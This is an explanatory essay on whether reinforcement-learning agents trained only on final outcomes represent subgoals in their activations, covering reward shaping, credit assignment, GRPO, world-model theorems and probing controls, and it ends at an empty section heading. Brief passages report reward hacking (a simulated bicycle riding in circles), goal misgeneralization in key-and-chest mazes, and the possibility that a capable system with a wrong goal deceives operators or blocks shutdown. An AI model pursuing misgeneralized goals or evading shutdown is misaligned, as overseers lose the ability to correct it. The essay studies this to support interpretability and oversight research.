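# Subgoal representations in models trained by reinforcement learning on final outcomes

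## What are subgoals, and what is a reward that pays only for the outcome?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule assigns numbers called rewards, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. Often the reward depends only on the final outcome. A chess program is rewarded for winning, and a language model is rewarded for giving the right final answer to a mathematics problem. Reaching such an outcome takes several steps, and a person taking them usually has the next one in mind as a thing to get done, which is roughly what "subgoal" means. Does a neural network trained with such a reward have something similar, a pattern in its internal numbers that represents the next thing to get done and helps determine what it does?

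### A key, a chest and a single payment

For example, a 5 × 5 grid could contain an agent, a key and a locked chest, each in the same place at the start of every attempt. The agent can move one square up, down, left or right. It picks up the key by stepping onto it. Stepping onto the chest opens it only if the agent has the key. The key is 4 moves from the starting square, and the chest is 6 moves from the key. The agent receives a reward of 1 for opening the chest and no reward for anything else.

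This grid can illustrate most of the basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The *state* is whatever about the present situation matters for what happens next, which here means the square the agent stands on and whether it has the key. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, even if it is a bad rule such as "always go left". An *episode* is one attempt, which runs until the chest opens or the agent reaches some limit (say 100 moves), and then everything resets. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a standard account of these terms, propose that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals passing between an agent and its surroundings: states, actions and rewards. There is no separate signal for subgoals. The reward defines the goal, and whether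 the agent has the key is part of the state.

In ordinary language, fetching the key is a subgoal, an intermediate result that the agent pursues because it helps with something later, whereas a terminal goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In the same textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, a man called Phil makes breakfast. He walks to the cupboard to get the cereal and gets a spoon to eat it with, all in order to be fed. The subgoals in this example are easy to see, but it is harder to tell whether they are in the agent or only in our description of what it does.

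One more term helps with that. A *value function* is an estimate of the reward to expect from a given state onwards. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so that the value of state $s$ under policy π is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots]$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the next action. Set γ to 0.9 and suppose the agent plays perfectly. On the square next to the chest with the key in hand, it is one move from payment, so the value is 1. On the same square without the key, it has to walk 5 moves back and 6 moves forward again, and the value drops to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The key has never paid a thing, and yet its usefulness shows up in the values.

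An agent could have a perfect value function, and act perfectly on it, without anything that singles out the key as a subgoal, the place where one stage ends and another begins. Along the agent's best path, the values run 0.39, 0.43, 0.48, 0.53, then 0.59 when it picks up the key, then 0.66, and so on up to 1. Each move multiplies the value by the same amount, so the move that picks up the key looks exactly like the moves before and after it.

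### Paying for the key as well

The reward in this grid is *outcome-only*, meaning it depends only on the final result of the episode. A *shaped* reward also rewards intermediate events chosen by the designer. Studies of nearly the same task have used both kinds. In the KeyChest grid of *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent gets +1 for picking up the key and +5 for opening the chest. This reward is shaped because picking up the key is an intermediate step. The paper calls it "sparse", which only means that most steps give zero reward, so a reward can be both sparse and shaped.

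The Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a widely available test environment, is closer to the pure case. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The reward is 0 for failure and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success, so an agent that succeeds in half the allowed steps gets 0.55. Although the reward depends on speed, it is still outcome-only because the agent gets nothing for picking up the key or unlocking the door. However, the environment also sends the agent a line of text, the "mission", which contains an instruction to use the key on the door and then go to the goal. A designer who feeds that line to the network supplies the subgoals through the input instead of the reward.

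An agent rewarded for a useful step may pursue that step at the expense of the final outcome, which is a reason to reward only the outcome. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess agent only for winning and never for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture pieces and lose the game. They write that the reward is for communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, cites a case from 1998 in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were teaching a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point.

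Rewarding the agent for picking up the key has the same problem. If the agent could also drop the key, and every pickup earned a reward of 1, it could earn far more by picking up and dropping the key until time ran out than by opening the chest once.

There is a repair, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every state $s$ a number Φ(s), its "potential", and add to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

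$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential Φ be 1 with the key and 0 without it, and keep γ at 0.9. Picking up the key now gives a reward of 0.9. Dropping it on the next move gives −1, which is discounted to −0.9, so the loop's total reward is zero. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that bonuses of this form never change which policies are best, and that any other kind of added bonus can, without further assumptions about the task. The potential can also follow subgoals. In one of their test grids, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential tracked how many it had collected. Potentials of this sort cut learning time substantially.

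Some shaping is safe for the policy, but it doesn't make the training signal outcome-only, because the designer has still decided that holding the key matters and built that decision into the reward in every episode. If a network represents "get the key" after this kind of training, it may have worked out the subgoal itself or picked it up from the designer's hint, and we can't tell which from the finding alone. That is why it matters exactly what a given system was rewarded for in training.

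### Where a subgoal can be found

Suppose the trained agent always walks to the key and then to the chest. Getthe key is then a subgoal in its *behaviour*, and an observer will naturally describe it as one. But the agent's policy could be a simple lookup table. The grid has 25 squares, and the agent either has the key or doesn't, so the table needs at most 50 rows, each giving one direction to move. If the directions are correct, the agent fetches the key in every episode, even though no row represents the key as a thing to get. The subgoal is the observer's summary of those directions. *Introduction*, by Sutton and Barto, lists lookup tables alongside policies that run an extensive search before each action. On a small enough problem, the two kinds of policy can look identical from the outside.

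A subgoal can also appear in *written text*. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. A model given the grid as a word puzzle may well write "first find the key". This is much more explicit than an arrow in a table, but it is more informative only if the sentence is connected to how the model picks its moves. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says one reason it studies the insides of models is that their stated reasoning sometimes differs from what they are actually doing. A model might also work out an intermediate step without writing it down.

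The remaining place to look is in the *activations*. A neural network does a large amount of simple arithmetic in layers. For the grid, the input might be a few numbers giving the positions of the agent, the key and the chest, plus a 1 or a 0 for whether the agent has the key. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own factors, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. The last layer produces four numbers, one for each move, and the agent usually makes the move with the largest number. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers between the input and the output. The network computes them afresh for each input, so they change during an episode. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives essentially the same picture of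 a language model, in which words go in, words come out, and the activations are the long lists of numbers in between.

A recurrent network also carries some of its activations from one step to the next, in a list of numbers called a *hidden state* that it updates at every step. This gives the network a memory, so the hidden state is an obvious place to look for an intention that lasts longer than one move. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead computes a list of numbers at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of one), and it can use the numbers from earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

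A subgoal representation is a pattern in the network's activations that encodes a subgoal and that the network uses to choose its actions. A network whose input includes the key's position will almost certainly encode that position somewhere in its activations, just as it encodes the position of the walls, but this alone doesn't make it a subgoal representation. A subgoal representation would mean "the key is next", disappear once the agent has the key, and send the agent somewhere else if a researcher altered it. Researchers look for such patterns with probes, small models that read information out of activations. They then use interventions, which deliberately change the activations, to test whether the patterns affect the agent's actions.

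### Subgoals by design

For a long time, researchers who wanted an agent with subgoals built them in. This approach is called hierarchical reinforcement learning. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives its best-known formal version, which extends the idea of an action to an *option*, a course of action that can last many steps. An option has an initiation set (the states where the agent may start it), a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The paper's example is an option for opening a door. The agent can start it wherever there is a door, reaches for the knob and turns it, and stops when the door is open. For the grid, a researcher would write an option for fetching the key, which the agent can start whenever it lacks the key and which ends as soon as it has it, and a similar option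 for the chest. A higher-level policy then chooses between options, and the chosen option's policy selects the individual moves.

An option can learn its own policy if somebody supplies a target. In one experiment, Sutton and colleagues used a building of rooms joined by hallways. They assigned a value of +1 to the hallway each option was meant to reach and 0 to the wrong hallway, and set all the ordinary rewards to zero. Although the agent wandered at random, the values it learned for the hallway options approached the correct ones. The researchers had chosen the hallways themselves, and acknowledged that they "do not address the larger question of the source of the subgoals".

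*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), reports that it is still unclear what counts as good structure. A well-chosen hierarchy helps an agent explore and work out which of its decisions led to a reward. A poorly chosen one can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour, as when a ready-made door-opening skill fails on a door that sticks. Klissarov and colleagues also restate an old theoretical result that the best policy can always be written in terms of primitive actions alone. Hierarchy can therefore help learning, but good performance doesn't strictly require it, so one can't assume that an ordinary network will develop subgoals just because it gets good at a long task.

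Networks with no built-in hierarchy later became very good at long tasks. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) point to two such agents, which learned with primitive actions and reached superhuman skill at the video games StarCraft and Dota 2. Games can last up to an hour and take thousands of actions. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, had a shaped reward that covered things like kills and destroyed towers as well as wins. Raiman and colleagues asked what had taken the place of the hierarchy inside these networks.

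Models may not need reward to form subgoal representations. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the next actions of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. The data contained no rewards and no labels for the subgoals. In the grid-world version, a simple probe could still identify which location the expert was heading for, with more confidence as the evidence built up. The researchers then trained a small add-on for each subgoal that altered the activations halfway through the network. Switching these on in the right order made the agent complete longer sequences than it had seen in training, in new orders. This looks a lot like a subgoal representation, and it came from imitating agents that already had goals. Language models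 first learn from a huge amount of human writing, much of it by people pursuing goals, so a subgoal representation found in one after reinforcement learning may well have been there before.

Subgoals matter to AI safety researchers because developers know what they rewarded and can watch what a model does, but that isn't enough to determine what goal the model is pursuing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in mazes with keys and chests and rewarded them only for opening chests. In mazes with plenty of spare keys, the agents routinely tried to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting spare keys is harmless, but Langosco and colleagues warn that a highly capable system with the wrong goal might deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down, and steps like those could serve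 many different goals. Developers would want to catch such a step while it is still a plan, which might be possible if models represent their subgoals in their activations in a form that people can read. Otherwise, developers can rely only on the model's behaviour and what it writes.

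## How can a reward paid only at the end teach the steps before it?

In the grid with the key and the chest, the agent makes at least ten moves before it receives any reward, which is a single number. The agent can't tell from that number alone which moves helped. Working out which ones did is the problem of *credit assignment*. An agent can solve it by estimating how promising each intermediate state is, or by comparing whole attempts.

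### Credit from a value function

Suppose the agent is still learning and plays badly. From the square next to the key, it goes on to open the chest in 1 attempt out of 10. Once it has the key, it succeeds in 6 out of 10. If we ignore discounting (γ = 1), the value of a state is just the chance of success from there, so the value is 0.1 before the agent picks up the key and 0.6 after. Every move produces a learning signal, the *temporal-difference error*:

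$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The training signal for a move is the reward the agent has just received, plus the value of the state it has reached, minus the value of the state it left. Picking up the key takes the agent from a state valued at 0.1 to one valued at 0.6, so the signal is 0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5. Training makes moves with a positive signal more likely, so the agent learns to pick up the key even though it gets no immediate reward for doing so. Over a successful episode, the signals add up to the final reward of 1 minus the value of the starting state, so the value function in effect divides the final reward among the moves.

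Apart from the reward term, this formula is the same as the shaping bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell, with the value function as the potential. But here the agent estimates the potential from how its own attempts ended, so the reward still depends only on the outcome.

The estimates take a while to form. Let all values start at 0, and let each update move a value halfway towards its target. The first time the agent stumbles into the chest with the key in hand, only the last state before the chest changes, from 0 to 0.5. If the agent takes the same route again, the state before that one goes from 0 to 0.25. The information travels back one move per success, so on a ten-move route it takes ten successes to reach the starting square. (Practical methods usually spread each result over many moves at once, which is faster.)

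The +0.5 jump shrinks as the agent gets better at finding the key, because the value of the states before it picks up the key rises. For a perfect agent with accurate values, every move along the best path has a learning signal of exactly zero, including the one that picks up the key. So that move stands out in the learning signal only while the agent is still bad at the task.

### Credit from comparing attempts

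Developers often train language models without a value function. They use a *policy gradient* method, which raises the probability of actions in proportion to how well the attempts containing them turned out. If θ stands for the network's weights and π for its policy, each attempt changes the weights in the direction

$$\sum_t A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the change in weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely. The *advantage*, $A$, scales this change, and a negative advantage reverses it, making the action less likely. For a language model, each action is one token.

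Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets the advantage by having the model attempt the same problem several times. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the formula, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from the starting model.)

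If two of eight attempts at the grid succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Every step of an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, whether or not the step helped. If the agent bumped into a wall five times before it found the chest, each bump also gets +1.73.

The sorting happens across attempts. Say the agent fetched the key in both successes and in two of the failures. The advantages for fetching the key sum to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or +2.31 before rounding. A useless habit that turned up in one success and four failures sums to −0.58, so training discourages it. Abdulsalam and colleagues derive the general rule. If $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, its total is

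$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The part in brackets is how common the step is among successes minus how common it is among failures. A step that the task strictly requires appears in every success, so its total can never be negative. It falls to zero only when every failure contains the step too, as happens once the agent fetches the key every time. A useless habit should be about equally common in successes and failures, so its pushes cancel out over many groups. In any one group, though, it can easily score well by chance. A habit that occurred in both successes and only one failure would score +2.89, more than fetching the key did.

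GRPO learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate its successful attempts, including any useless steps in them. Abdulsalam and colleagues use this difference to explain why GRPO produced fewer invalid shortcuts than rejection fine-tuning in a symbol-rewriting task.

GRPO also works only when a group of attempts includes both successes and failures. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups.

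### A case where the steps provably emerge

These calculations show the direction of a single update, but not whether thousands of updates will produce a working procedure. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that they will for one small transformer and one task.

The task consists of two chains of numbered points, such as 7→2→5→4 and 3→8→1→6. The model receives all the links in scrambled order, followed by a starting point, say 7. It then writes one point after another until it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point ends the chain it started on (here 4) and 0 if it ends the other chain. The reward depends only on this final point, so the points before it don't have to follow the links. Choosing between the two ends at random would earn the reward half the time.

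Could the model just write the answer straight away? Not for long chains, on standard assumptions. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of rounds of computation per token, however long the chain is. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a fixed-depth transformer able to do the task in one step could also compute the result of a long series of rearrangements of five objects. That is impossible unless two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, turn out to be the same, and most complexity theorists believe they differ. Allowing any fixed number of written steps doesn't help. (The same limit restricts how much planning a language model can do without writing it down.)

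If it can write as many steps as it needs, even a one-layer transformer can solve the task by following the links from 2 to 5 to 4. However, Ran-Milo and colleagues construct weights that make the model step backwards most of the time and forwards occasionally, while almost never leaving the chain. The wandering can be made arbitrarily long, but the model eventually reaches the correct end and earns almost the same reward as it would by the direct route.

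So the reward doesn't choose between these procedures, but policy gradient does. The proof starts from a model that already has a slight preference for stepping forwards over backwards and some chance of switching chains. If a fixed share $c$ of the training examples start within a few links of the end, then after training for a time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

every step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, where $n$ is the length of the chain. Doubling the length of the chain multiplies this bound by four, and halving the share of easy examples doubles it. The result holds for starting points much further from the end than most of those in training.

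Training fails without easy examples. If every training example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

The reason is easiest to see from how the proof splits up the chance of success. Occasionally the model makes a long jump, a step that lands at least two places nearer to or further from an end. After a long jump, the symmetry of the two chains makes either end equally likely. Writing $h$ for the chance of at least one long jump, and $S_0$ for the chance of success without one, the overall chance of success is

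$$S = (1-h)\,S_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the model makes a long jump at 10% of steps and otherwise goes forwards. Starting 2 links from the end, it succeeds 90.5% of the time. If a small change in the weights cuts long jumps to 9%, success rises to 91.4%, a difference detectable in training. Starting 100 links from the end, the same improvement at every step raises success only from 50.001% to 50.004%, which barely changes the reward.

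Easy examples fix this because the model uses the same weights at every point. Once it has learned to step forwards near the end, where the reward is informative, it also steps forwards everywhere else.

I think easy examples are partly a hint from the designer, because whoever places the agent two links from the end has used some knowledge of which states are close to success. But the hint is weaker than a shaped reward, because it doesn't indicate which step to take from there.

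### From the proof to language models

The proof relies on many simplifying assumptions. The network has a single layer with linear attention. Training changes only the attention weights, following the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps. The model may write only points, never the same one twice in a row, and its initial weights treat all points symmetrically. The theorem also requires every training example to be either quite easy or quite hard, which Ran-Milo and colleagues think is a quirk of their proof method.

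They then trained one-layer transformers without these simplifications, from small random weights and with ordinary sampled attempts. On chains of 12 points, the model got 99.3% of test cases right and followed the links exactly in 94.2%. When they trained it only on starting points up to 4 links from the end and tested it on starting points up to 11 links away, it solved every case by following the links.

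They also trained two ordinary language models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on scrambled systems of 15 equations. Each variable is 0 or 1 and depends on up to two others, and the question asks for the value of one of them. The depth of a problem is the longest run of dependencies leading to that variable. GRPO rewarded the right final answer and the required output format, with nothing for the content of the reasoning. This is how the models did on problems of depth 14:

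| Depth of training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Each answer is 0 or 1, so guessing would score about the same as the top row. The models did far better when they trained only on problems easier than the test than when they trained on exactly the kind of problem in the test. Variety alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen reached 96.8% after training on three difficulty levels that included easy problems, but only 52.9% after training on three hard levels.

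A further experiment used a much smaller model that had already seen worked solutions to similar but easier problems. It solved 43% of the hardest problems after hard-only training and 85% after mixed training. This is a lenient measure, because a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct.

Ran-Milo and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.1, review 100 of the trained Qwen model's correct solutions to a version of the equation task with a single chain of dependencies. GPT-5.1 classified 98 as tracing the chain back from the target and then computing forwards. This is good evidence of subgoals in the written text, but not in the activations. Because the sample included only correct solutions, it also can't show what the model does when it answers incorrectly.

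### When the reward has nothing to select

Both the proof and the GRPO arithmetic assume a model that already does the right thing sometimes. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyzed how much can depend on this assumption. In their setting, each prompt has one correct response, a sequence of $N$ tokens with $k$ options for each. The reward is 1 if the entire sequence is right and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts only the model's final linear layer.

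If the base model produces the correct response with probability α, the number of attempts that must be checked during training grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. That number is manageable when α is 1%. But if the model guesses uniformly among k options for each of N tokens, α is $k^{-N}$, which is 1 in 10²⁰ for 20 tokens with 10 options each.

Overall accuracy therefore depends on the prompts where the base model is worst. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of being right on 95% of prompts and does no better than guessing on the other 5%. Reducing its overall error to 6% takes on the order of 100 queries to the reward, ignoring factors unrelated to the base model. Reducing it to 4% can take 10²⁰, because the model must then improve on prompts where it almost never receives a reward. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no learning algorithm with the same base model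 and outcome rewards can do substantially better. Better pretraining doesn't solve the problem in general either, because a pretraining method needs about as much data to do better than guessing on the hard prompts as it needs to solve most of them.

Checking the sequence after every token removes the problem, because the number of queries then grows with $N × k$, which is 200 in this example. But a reward for each correct token is a shaped reward, and giving it requires someone to already know the correct intermediate steps.

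One synthetic test used sequences of 128 tokens and prompts from 32 clusters. On four of the clusters, the base model's chance of a correct response was below one in a trillion. Training with outcome rewards left that chance at about zero, while rewarding each correct token raised it.

This failure differs from the one in the chain task. With hard chains, the model gets a reward about half the time, but the reward hardly depends on what the model did, so more attempts would mostly add noise. Here the reward would be perfectly informative if the model ever got one, and more attempts would eventually produce a success.

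The exponential bound is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for real language models. A mathematics problem usually has many acceptable solutions, and the reward checks only the final answer, so the chance of reaching a success is much higher than the chance of writing one particular sequence. Training also mixes easy and hard problems, and what a model learns on the easy ones can help with the hard ones, as it did in the chain task. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a model that learned to solve problems its base model had failed in all of 1,024 attempts. As the bound implies, though, an outcome-only reward can strengthen useful steps only if the model sometimes takes them, so a lot depends on what the model could do before training.

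### Taking the steps without representing them

Suppose training succeeds and the model reliably takes every step in the right order. Does it represent those steps before it takes them?

Outcome-only reward taught the one-layer transformer of Ran-Milo and colleagues to write a long sequence of useful steps in perfect order, but the model provably has no information about where it is going until the last step. Their formulas show that the network's output depends only on the scrambled list of links and the point the model wrote last. The network finds the link that leads out of that point and writes the point at the other end. It gives the right and wrong final answers exactly the same score until it is one link from the end. The model works like the lookup table from the grid, except that it can handle chains it has never seen.

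A network with one layer could hardly look ahead, but deeper networks can, and perhaps they do. The example still shows that a network's training signal and behaviour are not enough to establish that it has a plan.

The inference may work for agents that are good at *many* things. The best-known version of the idea that controlling something requires a model of it is the "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970). Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this theorem proves much less than its reputation suggests. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a good regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, which is also true of a thermostat stuck on "off".

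Their own theorem is much better. It concerns an agent that accepts goals as instructions, where a goal can be a list of up to $n$ subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between such lists. The agent sees the full state of a finite world in which it can get from any state to any other. Suppose that for every such goal its chance of success is at least $1 - f$ times the best possible, where $f$ is its failure rate. Then an observer who sees only how the agent responds to goals can reconstruct the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

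$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}$$

If an action works half the time and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 subgoals in a row, and at most 0.07 for one that can handle 101.

The observer can reconstruct probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. The observer offers the agent two goals for ten pushes: have the door open at most $r$ times, or have it open more than $r$ times. The agent's first move, left or right, commits it to one of them. A competent agent chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is 6 or less and switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 7. From this switch, the observer concludes that the door opens about 7 times in 10.

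Richens and colleagues tested this reconstruction on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. It became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer lists of subgoals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. They also proved that agents whose goals concern only the next state need no such model. These agents need to know only the best action for each immediate goal, and those actions reveal nothing definite about the probabilities.

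*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully see. It also reduces the range of goals an agent has to master for the theorem to apply.

How much of this bears on subgoals? Less than one would hope, I think, for several reasons.

The agent in the theorem is given its subgoals, as in the instruction "get the key, then open the chest". The more interesting case is an agent that is told only to open the chest and has to work out for itself that it needs the key. In the theorem, "eventually open the chest" is a single goal, even if it takes ten moves, and the theorem gives no useful bound for agents that can handle only single goals. It applies even less to an agent trained on one outcome in one grid, which would walk to the key even when offered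 a choice between two wagers about a door.

It is also unclear what it means for a policy to "contain" a model, because the theorem applies to any rule that turns histories and goals into actions, including an enormous lookup table. Richens and colleagues argue that a capable network must encode a world model in its activations, because the policy is a function of the activations. But the observer assembles the model from the agent's responses to many different goals, and the network computes new activations for each one, so the whole model may not be present in the activations at any one time.

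A defender could reply that no real network is big enough to be that table. A network of ordinary size that handles a vast range of goals has to reuse its computations, and a model of the world is an obvious thing to reuse. I find this fairly persuasive, but it is an argument about what is likely, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

Having a world model is different from having a plan. A network could represent that a key opens the chest without representing that the key is its current goal, just as a map shows every road but not where the driver is headed. Richens and colleagues state that their result proves that a model exists, not that it is used for planning.

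*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses more directly what a network must hold in memory. Suppose the agent can't see whether it has the key and has to remember. Two histories can then end in the same view, one with the key and one without. The agent has to bet on whether the chest will open if it tries it, and the right bet wins 90% of the time in each case. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories has to bet the same way in both, so it loses at least 44% of its achievable success on average across the two. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore have different memories of the two histories.

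That constrains the inside of the network, and it requires only good average performance. But as Nayebi acknowledges, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never require it to tell apart. The required memory could also be as small as a single number that is 0 until the agent picks up the key and 1 afterwards. That number could be part of a representation of "the key is next", or it could just be a record of what has happened that the rest of the network looks up.

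## What would show that a network represents a subgoal?

To tell a representation of "the key is next" from a mere record of whether the agent has the key, researchers need tests that a record would fail. From weakest to strongest, roughly, the evidence for a subgoal representation would be that:

1. a probe can read the subgoal from the activations
2. it does so better than the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network
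3. it does so well before the agent reaches the subgoal
4. changing the activations sends the agent towards a different subgoal
5. the representation disappears when the subgoal stops being useful, even if the agent never reached it.

### Reading the subgoal

The usual probe is linear. For each possible answer $k$ it has a list of weights $w_k$, as long as the list of activations $g$. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score:

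$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the option with the highest score. Suppose $g$ is just (2, 1), and the probe's weights are (1, −0.5) for "key next" and (−1, 1) for "chest next". The scores are 1.5 and −1, which the softmax function converts to a 92% probability for the key. To find such weights, a researcher runs the agent through many episodes, labels each step with what the agent fetched next, and fits the probe to those labels without changing the network's own weights.

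In the 5 × 5 grid, this probe would give almost no evidence that the network represents a subgoal. "Key next" is true exactly when the agent lacks the key, and the input already shows whether the agent has it, so a probe on the raw input would be right every time.

A useful test needs a task where working out the next subgoal takes some computation. Suppose a maze's walls change between episodes, and it contains a red key and a blue key, either of which opens the chest. The agent takes whichever key makes the whole trip shorter. That choice depends on the entire maze, so a linear probe on the input would often predict it incorrectly. If a linear probe on the activations predicts it correctly several moves ahead, the network has probably done some of the computation needed to choose the key.

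The probe has to be simple, or it might compute the subgoal itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input.

The choice of baseline matters too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their smallest probe read the network's activations for one square of the board, and its baseline read only the raw contents of that square. This baseline is easy to beat, because the activations for a square can include information from the rest of the board. Using larger patches helped the baseline much more than the probe. An untrained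 network with the same architecture would be a fairer comparison, since it also mixes information across squares.

Probes can score well even on untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, and 96.3% on a version whose context-reading layers had never been trained. To measure how much a probe can memorize, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probe to predict those tags. They call this a *control task*, and they define *selectivity* as the real score minus the control score. The linear probe got 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored almost the same on the real task (97.3%), but it got 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

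*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this measure's assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. The paper reports that its own method got 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems fair, because activations that make words easy to tell apart also make random tags easy to memorize.

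*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the wider dispute over how powerful probes should be. Some researchers want the most powerful probe available, to measure how much information the activations contain. Others report the probe's complexity alongside its accuracy. For subgoals, the case for simple probes is stronger, because if only a powerful probe can find a subgoal, the probe may be computing it from other information in the activations.

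### Position, habit and value

Even a simple probe can detect something other than the subgoal. In the original grid, the agent is mostly on one set of squares before it has the key and on another set afterwards, so a probe that recovers the agent's position would look like a good probe for "key next".

The control is to compare states in which the agent stands on the same square. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does the equivalent for language models. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will work when transplanted. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. The paper therefore trains a second set of probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in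 another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the maze, a researcher would shuffle the labels "red key", "blue key" and "chest" among states that share a square.

The probe could also be reading the *value estimate*. Along the best path in the original grid, the value is at most 0.53 while the key is next and at least 0.59 once the agent has it, so a single cut-off separates the two stages. The control is to compare states that have the same value. For example, the value is 0.59 both for an agent that is 3 moves from the key, with the chest 3 moves beyond the key, and for an agent that has the key and is 6 moves from the chest. A probe that reads only the value must give the same answer for both.

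*Habit* is harder to exclude. The agent may go to a key at the start of every episode whether or not it needs one. Probing alone can't rule this out, because the labels come from what the agent does. The researcher has to make the key useless before the agent reaches it, for example by opening the chest when the agent is two moves from the key. If the "key next" pattern vanishes and the agent turns towards the chest, the pattern depends on whether the key is useful. If the pattern stays, it may reflect a habit, or the key may have become a goal in its own right, as perhaps happened with Langosco and colleagues' agents that collected spare keys.

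If the pattern vanished only when the agent picked up the key, the evidence would be much weaker, because a record of whether the agent has the key would also change at that moment. The test is also fair only if the agent has encountered open chests in training. Otherwise, it may keep heading for the key because it hasn't learned that an open chest makes the key unnecessary.

### Changing the activations

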